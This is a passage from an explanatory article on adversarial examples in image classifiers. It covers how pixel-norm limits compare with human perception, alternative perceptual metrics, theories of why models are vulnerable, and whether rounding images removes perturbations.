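Without any limit, an attacker could replace the panda with a real gibbon, and the model's new answer would be correct. An L∞ limit prevents this with a single number, ε, and is easy to build into a search. A common attack, projected gradient descent, moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the model's loss, then pulls back any value more than ε from the original. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) repeat this ten times, with moves of two steps and an ε of eight steps, to make training images for a defence in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law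 and Human-Alignment Studies*.

The limit also makes it possible to prove that a model resists small perturbations of a given image. If every input value stays within ε of its original value, arithmetic gives the lowest and highest possible result of each weighted sum, layer by layer, up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation within ε can change the answer. Nobody knows how to state "a person would not notice" precisely enough for such a calculation.

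Goodfellow gives a reason to prefer the L∞ norm to the L2 norm. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.25 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 7, yet people can still read the digit. One 7 and one 9 in MNIST are only 3.21 apart in L2, so an L2 limit loose enough to allow that harmless noise would also allow an attacker to turn the 7 into the 9. An L∞ limit of 0.25 would allow the noise but prevent this change, because at least one pixel differs between the two digits by almost the full range.

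The usual limits are conventions. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended models, sets ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It also ranks CIFAR-10 models separately under an L2 limit of 0.5, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of 2.3 steps. The ranking helped to standardise these values, but neither 8/255 nor 4/255 appears to come from a measurement of human vision. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used norms to limit attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception. The rest gave no justification.

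### Equal norms, unequal visibility

In a 224×224 photograph of an overcast sky where every value is close to 200, moving each value up or down by one step at random produces a change with an L2 norm of 1.5. This fine noise is near the limit of visibility on a plain background. Raising every value by one step has the same norm but only makes the sky about 1% brighter, and a viewer without the original has nothing to compare it with.

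A smooth patch of 28×28 pixels can have the same L2 norm. The patch covers one sixty-fourth of the picture, so each of its values can rise by eight steps. It is about half a degree wide at 60 pixels per degree, and its contrast with the sky around it is 9%. Observers can detect a bar of similar length on a plain background at about 1% contrast, so the patch would be obvious.

The L∞ norm does separate the patch from the other two changes, since it is eight steps for the patch and one step for each of the others. But it would also be eight steps if only one value in the picture had changed by that much, which no one would notice. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, many participants saw no difference even when one red value in a photograph had changed by 128 steps, sixteen times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

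The same participants adjusted several other kinds of change. If a norm measured visibility, all the just-noticeable changes to one picture would have the same norm. In a photograph of a cat, the median participant noticed a rectangle of 8×12 pixels at 35 steps and one of 101×101 pixels at 12 steps, so the L∞ norm fails this test. In a picture of a macaw, the L2 norm of a just-noticeable change was about 4.1 for an adversarial perturbation and 17.3 for a change that moved every value towards mid-grey, so the L2 norm fails too.

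L2 and L∞ belong to a family of norms, (|r₁|^p + … + |rₙ|^p)^(1/p), in which p is 2 for L2 and grows without limit for L∞. When s values each change by a, the norm is a·s^(1/p), wherever in the picture those values are. Sen and colleagues therefore changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or grouped around the eyes. The medians were 62 steps for the scattered values and 37 for those around the eyes, a difference that no choice of p can account for.

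In the panda image, participants noticed a change to a large central rectangle at 6 steps, but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5 steps. By every norm in the family, the whole-picture change should be easier to see at equal strength. Sen and colleagues suspect the panda's black-and-white fur made the rectangle's boundary stand out.

The best approximation tested was the norm with p = 3, though the fit was still loose. Its formula is the same as the one used to model how human vision pools weak signals, with β = 3. However, a norm pools the raw changes in pixel values, whereas human vision pools its responses to a pattern, which depend on how fine the pattern is and what surrounds it.

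### Large changes that people overlook

If a photograph shifts sideways by one pixel, most viewers won't notice unless they can switch between the two versions. But where a dark edge with a pixel value of 40 meets a bright background of 220, the shift changes some values by 180 steps, more than 22 times the limit of 8/255.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018), Sharif, Bauer and Reiter measured the changes in two CIFAR-10 pictures that another group had shifted and rotated slightly to fool a network. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers in each picture had changed, and the largest change was at least 222 steps. The L2 norm of the change was at least 15.8, more than thirty times the RobustBench limit. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models trained against small L∞ changes remain vulnerable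 to small rotations and shifts.

### Changes within a limit that alter what people call the picture

Sharif and colleagues also tested whether a small norm guarantees that people will still give an image its original label. They recruited 399 people online and showed each 25 small images, enlarged up to four times, with ten possible labels. Some participants saw unaltered images, others images altered to fool a network, and the rest images altered to fool both a network and people. The two kinds of alteration had the same or nearly the same norm.

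For the digits, a member of the team edited pixels by hand while watching the network's outputs. For the CIFAR-10 pictures, a gradient-based attack searched for changes that gave either high or low structural similarity to the original. Structural similarity is a measure of image quality that compares local patterns.

| Limit | Images | People's accuracy, unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
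|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% of pixels changed | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 norm of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ norm of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

These limits are large. An L∞ norm of 0.1 is 25.5 steps, and the L2 limit is twelve times the one in RobustBench. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people. The test also measured what people called the picture, not whether they saw the change.

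Even when no pixel value changes by more than 8/255, an image can stop fitting its label. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 network within that limit and showed people some of the images that had fooled it. From this small test, they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels, so a network that answered as people do would score only about 90%. One picture labelled "horse" had changed enough that people disagreed with the label.

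### Changes that people see and models ignore

A model can also be too insensitive to changes in an image. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as a change that alters the class a person would assign but not the model's answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found such changes within the limits on pixel change where defences are supposed to be robust.

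For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program searched the dataset for the closest digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then changed the original towards that digit as far as the limit on pixel change, ε, allowed. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. The program succeeded for 21% of the digits at an ε of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers altered digits by hand at 0.4, 88% of the changes succeeded.

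One defence came with a proof that it would classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 computer-made examples, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-made ones, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the right label never changes within that limit. A follow-up, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), used labels from people because it found that the earlier program could not determine the new labels correctly.

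Networks trained to resist small changes agreed with people less often. When a change of 0.3 altered people's answer, an undefended network agreed with their new answer on 33% of the digits, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on none. An ε of 0.3 is 76 steps, far above the usual limit for photographs, but even networks trained at less than 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem with photographs. They replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19, and compared it with random noise of the same norm. They call the noise imperceptible, which is doubtful because it amounts to about 9 to 12 steps per value at the usual input sizes. But the noisy picture still shows a bird, and any L2 limit that allows the noise also allows the pineapple.

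They also prove that a perfect distance, one that always places two pictures of the same class closer together than two of different classes, would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a distance and one labelled example per class, anyone could classify a new picture correctly by finding the nearest example. The proof applies to distances that match the classes people assign to pictures. It doesn't rule out a distance that predicts only whether people can see a difference, because that doesn't require classifying the pictures.

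Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual limit and finds that models can be insensitive to much larger changes. The attack must change a picture by at least a given L2 norm while preserving the model's correct answer. It lowers the model's loss for that answer and moves the picture away from the original whenever the two get too close. On CIFAR-10, the model kept its answer with nearly full confidence at a norm of 16, a root-mean-square change of about 74 steps. At that norm, many pictures had become coloured noise. Borji analysed only pictures that kept their label, but the attack succeeded almost every time.

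A second network, standing in for human viewers, still recognised 48.5% of these pictures. It recognised only about 15% when they were altered with random noise of the same norm instead, so changes of equal size again did different amounts of damage. Borji suggests that the attack is less destructive because it must use part of the allowed change to preserve the model's answer. A pilot with five people supported the finding that people and the attacked model respond differently, but it had too few participants to compare the attack with noise. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success.

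### What could replace a norm?

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two pictures one small window at a time. It combines how similar the windows are in average brightness and contrast with the correlation between their patterns of light and dark. A score of 1 means the pictures are identical. Unlike norms, SSIM takes local structure into account, but it is sensitive to alignment. Sharif and colleagues report a score of only 0.36 for a picture of a horse and a slightly transformed copy, and 0.89 for pictures of two different animals.

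In the sky example, SSIM also wrongly rates the obvious patch as closer to the original than the one-step noise. With its standard constants and 7×7-pixel windows, it gives the patch about 0.998 and the noise about 0.983. The patch scores so high because SSIM compares contrast only within each window, and most windows lie entirely inside or outside the patch.

Colour-difference formulas convert each pixel to a scale on which equal distances should look equally different. They can account for the eye's greater sensitivity to green than to blue, so an attacker can make larger changes where the colour shift is less noticeable. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *GreedyFool* that an attack based on colour distance alone still ignores texture.

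A just-noticeable-difference map gives each part of a picture its own threshold. The formula in *GreedyFool* sets this threshold at 20 steps on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white. Liu and colleagues combine this threshold with the amount of texture around each pixel and a weight for each colour channel. Their map would let an attacker change dark fur more than a mid-grey wall. But it applies the same threshold to a single pixel as to a large shape. People can see a bar on a plain background at less than one step, so the minimum of 3 steps is too high for it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* that newer maps also use how fine the patterns are and what the picture shows.

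Learned perceptual distances pass both pictures through a trained network and compare the network's internal activity on each. The best known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a version built on AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with how visible people found the changes from seven attacks, each at three strengths. The attacks included noise, compression, small distortions of shape and changes of colour, a range that no single norm covers.

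However, adversarial perturbations can also distort a distance computed by a network. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that imperceptible changes can reverse a metric's ranking of which of two pictures is closer to a third, while people's judgement stays the same. Sen and colleagues found a related problem with distances computed from the last hidden layer of the Inception network. For just-noticeable changes to the macaw, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for an adversarial perturbation. The distance overstated how visible the perturbation was because the perturbation was designed to change what the network computes.

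### Attacks with no norm limit

Some attackers set no limit on pixel change and instead recolour a picture or redraw it with an image generator. They often call the results imperceptible because the pictures look natural. *SCOOTER* tested six such attacks with 346 people who had passed tests of colour vision and comprehension.

Each person rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 altered ones, mixed together and shown one at a time without the original. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). This produced 34,600 ratings, not counting the attention checks.

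A study may find no difference between altered and real pictures only because its sample is too small, so the researchers used an equivalence test. An attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of the two sets differ by less than 0.2. The researchers based that margin on how much the average rating of real photographs varied in their first three experiments.

All six attacks failed. Real photographs averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, depending on the experiment, and altered ones between −0.52 and −1.69. The smallest gap between the two was 1.1 points, more than five times the margin. Participants easily identified the pictures from most attacks as altered, although the average for the subtlest attack was between "unsure" and "probably modified".

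The attacks had to fool an adversarially trained network, which the researchers note may have required larger changes than fooling an ordinary network would. Participants also knew they were looking for alterations. *SCOOTER* did not test norm-limited attacks, so it can't show that those are harder to see.

The study also compared the ratings with 15 automatic measures of how much an altered picture differs from its original. Even the best measure rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3 with the ratings, and for three attacks the correlation was close to zero. This is much weaker than the 0.94 for LPIPS, but *SCOOTER* compared individual pictures within each attack, and a measure can rank attacks well by average visibility yet poorly predict how visible the change is in a single picture.

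### Norms as a minimum test

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that norms remain the usual stand-in for visibility. There is a good case for keeping them as a minimum test, because an attacker who can change a picture in any way can also make small changes to its pixels. A model that fails the limited test is therefore not secure against the freer attacker. *Critical Checkpoints for Evaluating Defence Models Against Adversarial Attack and Robustness* (2022) similarly argues that a defence that does badly within norm limits is much less likely to hold up in real use.

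The test also still separates models from people. The best CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained reached 74% robust accuracy at 8/255, a record in 2024 but well below their estimate of 90% for people. Invalid images can't explain the remaining gap.

Passing the test means less, because the test doesn't cover shifts, rotations or changes of colour, and Tramèr and colleagues found in experiments that training a model to pass it can make the model ignore changes that matter. The choice of ε also depends on the claim. A limit of one step almost guarantees that people won't notice the change, whatever its pattern, except on smooth backgrounds. At 8/255, many people can see the change, so a failure is evidence that the model classifies the picture differently from people, but not that it responds to something they can't see.

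## Why do models rely on patterns that people do not use?

Every classifier gives different answers to some pairs of pictures that look the same. Changing one pixel value by one step at a time can turn a photograph that a model labels "panda" into one it labels "gibbon" in at most 255 × 150,528 moves, or about 38 million. At one of those moves the label stops being "panda", yet the pictures just before and after it differ by one step in one value, which no one could see. A person who had to name every picture in the sequence would also have to switch somewhere, so the existence of such pairs isn't a fault in the model.

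However, most pictures near the switch would be odd blends of the two animals, and a person would hesitate over them too. Clear, ordinary photographs also lie very close to a boundary, and this is what needs explaining. For example, nearly every bird picture that Redgrave and Czajka's undefended network had classified correctly was within one step of a wrong answer.

### Are models more sensitive to faint contrast?

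Cai and colleagues tested the image encoders of 45 models and found little support for the simple explanation that models detect fainter patterns than people do. An encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called features, for later processing. The researchers gave each encoder pairs of images, such as a plain grey field and the same field with faint stripes, and measured the angle between the two lists. In an encoder that matches human vision well, patterns that are just visible to people all produce about the same angle, and the angle grows with contrast. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with human vision.

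No encoder matched people closely on faint patterns, and for some encoders the angle was zero at most points near the human threshold. On stripes of varying fineness, the eight versions of DINOv2, a widely used encoder, scored between 0.40 and 0.53, while comparing the images without any encoder scored 0.47. The test is hard: even ColorVideoVDP, an image-quality measure built on knowledge of human vision, scored only 0.55. Cai and colleagues conclude that these models tend to be less sensitive to low contrast than people.

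The encoders matched people best on masking. One version of DINOv2 scored 0.98 for stripes hidden in noise, compared with 0.67 without an encoder. Cai and colleagues suggest this is because photographs are full of overlapping patterns but rarely contain a barely visible pattern on a plain background, so models learn much more about masking than about detecting faint patterns.

When the patterns were well above threshold, DINOv2 and another encoder, OpenCLIP, weakened the finest ones less than human vision does. The eye's optics blur such patterns, whereas a model receives the exact value of every pixel.

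These tests used regular stripes and random noise. An encoder that responds weakly to stripes may still respond strongly to an adversarial pattern of the same contrast. Models and people therefore seem to differ mainly in which patterns affect their answers, and much less in how sensitive they are to contrast overall.

### Patterns that predict the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that models respond to these patterns because the patterns carry information about the label. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it learns to use anything that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it.

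Their definitions start with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0,

where E means the average over all images. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

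E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

A useful feature that fails the second test is a non-robust feature.

A made-up example shows how a feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose that in photographs of cats each value is, on average, 0.1 steps above or below its usual level, in a fixed pattern, and that photographs of dogs have the opposite pattern. Each value also varies independently by about 10 steps from picture to picture, so a single value is little help in telling cats from dogs. But if a classifier adds up the differences from the usual level across all 150,528 values, with signs chosen to match the cat pattern, the average total is 3.9 standard deviations from zero, and the classifier is right more than 99.99% of the time. An attacker who moves every value one step against the pattern reverses it and makes it nine times as strong, so the classifier is almost always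 wrong. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear argument, but here the faint pattern is real evidence about the animal.

To test whether real perturbations contain such evidence, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each training picture and perturbed the picture until an ordinary network gave it that label. They then stored the picture under the new label, so one that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

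| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the last row, all the training pictures of a given class had the same wrong label. A network that had learned only what people can see would have repeated those wrong labels on the test pictures and scored about zero. Only the perturbations linked each label to the class it names, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs.

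When the new label is random, the perturbation may also slightly strengthen visible features of the new class. Gabriel Goh found that a network can gain a little accuracy from this effect, but it can't explain the result with fixed wrong labels. Preetum Nakkiran also built perturbations that fool a network but are useless for training another. Ilyas and colleagues therefore accept that predictive patterns are not the only cause of vulnerability.

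In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures. They started with an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the original training picture. Ordinary training on the resulting pictures produced a network with good accuracy, even under attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the pictures instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. A network's vulnerability to attack therefore depends partly on its training data.

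Their mathematical model shows why a classifier might give faint patterns so much weight. If each class follows a bell curve, with average images μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, the most accurate classifier uses the weights Σ⁻¹μ. When directions vary independently, this means dividing the class average in each direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose the averages are +1 and −1 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and +0.01 and −0.01 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The two directions predict the class equally well, but their weights are 1 and 100. Moving an image from one average to the other takes a change of 2 in the first direction and only 0.02 in the second. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries also depend on directions in which images hardly vary.

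*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that people may not use these patterns because they lack the visual acuity or cannot grasp fine patterns spread across a whole picture. Acuity is only part of the explanation, since people see no gibbon in the panda's perturbation even when it is amplified into obvious speckle. Human vision also pools faint signals weakly, which may be another reason.

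### Errors close to almost every picture

Geometric explanations don't depend on what the patterns mean. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a small region can lie close to nearly every point. On a high-dimensional sphere, for example, almost all the surface is close to the equator, wherever you draw it. If points are spread evenly and a classifier divides the space into a few regions of reasonable size, most points therefore have a neighbour with a different label, as *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises.

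*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied this with an artificial task in 500 dimensions. A network had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere still found errors. For points on the inner sphere, these errors were 0.18 away on average. That is very close, since no two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were less than 1.25 apart.

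Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the average point within 0.10 of an error. Reducing the rate to one in 10 million raises that limit only to 0.23.

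This theorem applies only to models that make errors. With a constant supply of new training points, a simpler network learned the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. Trained on only a million points, the same network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along more than half of the 500 axes. A test on random points can therefore miss errors that lie close to most of those points.

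Photographs don't lie on spheres, so Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied similar reasoning to noisy copies of a picture. Suppose the boundary near the picture is flat, and the model misclassifies a share μ of copies with random noise of standard deviation σ. The distance from the original picture to its nearest error is then

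d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1, or about 25 steps, and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23. The number of values in the image doesn't affect d, but it does affect the size of the noise, because a typical noisy copy lies σ√n from the original. That distance is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 39 for a 224×224 colour image. Spread over the larger image, a perturbation of 0.23 averages 0.15 steps per value. At that size, if a model makes occasional errors in noise that anyone can see, there is also an error too close to the original for an 8-bit file to store.

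The formula assumes flat boundaries, which neural networks don't have, but its predictions were close for most of the test pictures. For example, an ImageNet classifier labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the attack found an error at 0.024, where the label was "indri", a kind of lemur.

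This explains how close the errors are, given how often a model fails in noise, but not why models fail in noise that people can see through. Training on noisy pictures reduces the problem without removing it. One CIFAR-10 network classified 99.9% of its noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of new ones. Another network, trained with noise, was 57% accurate on very noisy ImageNet pictures but only 10% accurate on JPEG versions of them. For one picture, compression changed its answer from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%, although people find such compression differences hard to spot. So even without an attack, models can be sensitive to details that people overlook.

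The theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* covers classifiers that make no errors, but it has little force for the usual limits on pixel change. For a class that the classifier assigns to no more than half of all possible images, the share of pictures that it misclassifies, or that have an adversarial example within ε, is at least

1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

U is the greatest density of the class relative to an even spread over all possible images, so it is at least 1. For an L∞ limit of 8/255, the formula gives −4 or less, which guarantees nothing. The paper concludes that vulnerability comes mainly from how the images are distributed, not from the number of dimensions.

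### Features that share directions

A further explanation concerns how networks store what they learn. ResNet-18, a common classifier, computes the scores of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a list of 512 numbers. Researchers often assume that each class, or any other property a network represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of such numbers. In 512 dimensions, 1,000 directions can't all be at right angles, so some must overlap. This arrangement is called superposition. When the network measures how strongly property j is present, it gets

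aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every other property i,

where aᵢ is the strength of property i and vᵢ is its direction. The sum is interference from the other properties. It stays small for ordinary pictures, because few properties are strongly present at once, but an attacker can raise many of them slightly. If 100 properties each rise by 0.05 and overlap with property j by 0.1, they add 0.5 to it.

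In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on small artificial networks, controlling how much the feature directions overlapped. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, the directions settled at right angles and all 1,000 attacks failed. When it had to fit 90 classes into 30 dimensions, attacks succeeded, and they closely matched the best perturbation calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 (1 means the same direction).

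They then trained vision transformers, a common type of image model, and attacked them with changes of up to two steps. When the last layer had only two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted much of the attacks' side effects. For instance, a perturbation that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89, but it fell to 0.16 when the last layer had ten dimensions.

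Those correlations were measured only on successful attacks, so attacks also worked where the overlaps explained little. Properties may also overlap in earlier layers, which this test did not measure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that a possible main cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to store 100 properties in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. They also studied ResNet18 using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to split a model's internal activity into distinct features. An attack that repeatedly recomputed the gradient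 raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128.

Researchers can't yet adjust superposition directly in a full-sized network, so for networks of that size Gorton and Lewis could show only that robust training appears to reduce it. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also cautions that a formula for the attack does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

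If superposition is the cause, perturbations look like noise because they shift many unrelated properties that happen to overlap with the target. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled pictures challenge this account, since training on one network's accidental overlaps should not help another network recognise real cats. Gorton and Lewis answer that the perturbations combine features that are useful in themselves. Stevinson and colleagues add that networks trained on similar data can develop similar overlaps. In their artificial task, the share of attacks that also worked on a second network rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the training data forced the networks into the same arrangement. The two accounts may therefore be partly compatible, with the data determining which patterns are useful and the network's limited space determining which of them interfere.

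### How much of image space does one class fill?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at all the images that a network would confidently assign to a class, including images that no camera would produce. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set

{x : p(c | x) > 0.9},

where x is any possible image and p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to c. To sample this set, they start with random noise and follow the gradient to raise the probability of c, stopping when it exceeds 90%.

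They measure the size of the set mainly by its participation ratio, which counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²).

D is the number of values in an image. Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along the others. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is k.

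| Model | Values per image | Photographs of one class | Network's manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

A second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 dimensions for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the network's manifold.

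CLIP scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, so Salvatore and colleagues used a minimum similarity score of 0.6 instead of a probability. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple description such as "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25. The images they produced looked like noise, but CLIP scored them far higher than real photographs. The manifold for a string of random letters was about as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

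Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the space, so every picture lies close to every class. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid that has d dimensions and a random centre. Its expected squared distance from a random image is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when squared. Each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent therefore adds 1/6. In the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part of that distance beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts.

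For CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid with a large enough R lies at a squared distance of about 509. In the researchers' simulation, with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell to about 50 when the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions. (The formula gives only about 11 in that case, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by eight steps moves it an L2 distance of only 1.7. The ellipsoid therefore explains how extra dimensions bring a class closer, but not why the class is close enough for an ordinary attack to reach.

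The researchers then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. As they predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had manifolds with fewer dimensions that lay further from random images. The squared distance ranged from nearly zero for the largest manifolds to about 600 for the smallest. Even for the most robust networks, the manifolds had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for photographs. Images sampled from most of the manifolds looked like noise. A few images from the most robust networks looked like horses, dogs or deer. These came from some of the smallest manifolds, with participation ratios as low as 80.

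The relation is less consistent for individual networks. One with a robust accuracy of 43% still had a participation ratio of 3,016 for "frog", almost the same as a standard network's typical 3,060. A network can therefore gain considerable robustness while some of its manifolds stay nearly as large. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to shrink its manifolds, so the comparison can't show that shrinking them would make a network robust.

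### Is the comparison with people fair?

Salvatore and colleagues use photographs in the datasets to estimate the number of dimensions in the set of images that people would assign to a class, such as cat. But people would also recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise added. That noise can point in any of the 3,072 directions, so the full set of images that people would call a cat has 3,072 dimensions. The same is true of any robust model, because by definition it keeps its answer under every small change. Robustness in people or models therefore can't come from having few dimensions in the strict sense.

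The participation ratio partly avoids this problem because it gives faint variation little weight. Suppose the values in photographs of one class have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the participation ratio is 10. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of eight steps raises the ratio only to 10.3. Noise of 64 steps raises it to about 40, still far below 3,060.

But the sampling method also tends to produce a high ratio for the network. Each search starts from random noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and a standard network needs only a small change before it is 90% confident. The samples therefore keep nearly all the variation of the noise. Because a short search produces both a small distance from random images and a high ratio, the distance and the number of dimensions are not independent evidence. The researchers did check the distance from real photographs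 for one class, "truck", and found that it closely tracked the distance from noise across the networks.

The claim that networks accept exponentially more images than people do is about volume, and it doesn't require a difference in dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, a region that extends 1% further than another in every direction has about 19 trillion times the volume. It is still true that standard networks confidently assign classes to images that look like noise, and that a small change to almost any image can cause this. Nobody would call those images cats, although the study did not ask people to label them.

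### Robust accuracy in 2026

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues wrote that neural networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. The four CIFAR-10 networks they use as examples have robust accuracies of 0%, 43%, 60% and 71% at eight steps. The network that scores 0% is the standard one, which classifies 94.8% of unaltered pictures correctly. Another of their 18 networks, by Bartoldson and colleagues, reaches 74%. On ImageNet, the standard ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.5% on unaltered pictures to 0% under attack.

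Models that learn from pictures and text together still have this problem. The CLIP results show that such training doesn't by itself stop a model from matching noise to a description. But those searches could change an image by any amount, so they don't measure robustness at a small ε. The 2026 attacks on large vision-language models had limits much larger than one or two steps, so their success doesn't show how often a change that small would be enough.

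## Does rounding, compressing or blurring an image remove the perturbation?

If models respond to faint patterns that people don't use, one remedy is to discard faint detail by rounding, compressing or blurring the image before the model processes it. Rounding seems to need no extra step, because ordinary image files already store whole numbers. The protection it gives depends on when the rounding happens and whether the attacker has allowed for it.

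### Saving a perturbed picture

Saving an image in 8 bits erases any change smaller than half a step, so the smallest perturbation the file can hold is one step in one value.

Much of the research ignores this limit. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, looked at 25 conference papers from 2019 and found that 88% proposed attacks whose results contained fractional pixel values and so weren't digital images. They point out that a classifier could block most of these attacks by checking that its input consists of whole numbers.

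When Bonnet and colleagues rounded such results to the nearest whole numbers, the classifier almost always went back to the right answer. The fast gradient sign method changes every value by the same ε, so rounding erases the whole perturbation if ε is below half a step and enlarges it to a full step if ε is between half a step and one step.

Other attacks change some values more than others. If the changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 steps, only about 1.2% of them exceed half a step, and rounding erases the rest. The most efficient arrangement under an L2 limit makes each change proportional to the model's weight for that value. In that case, the rounded perturbation keeps about 18% of its effect on a weighted sum.

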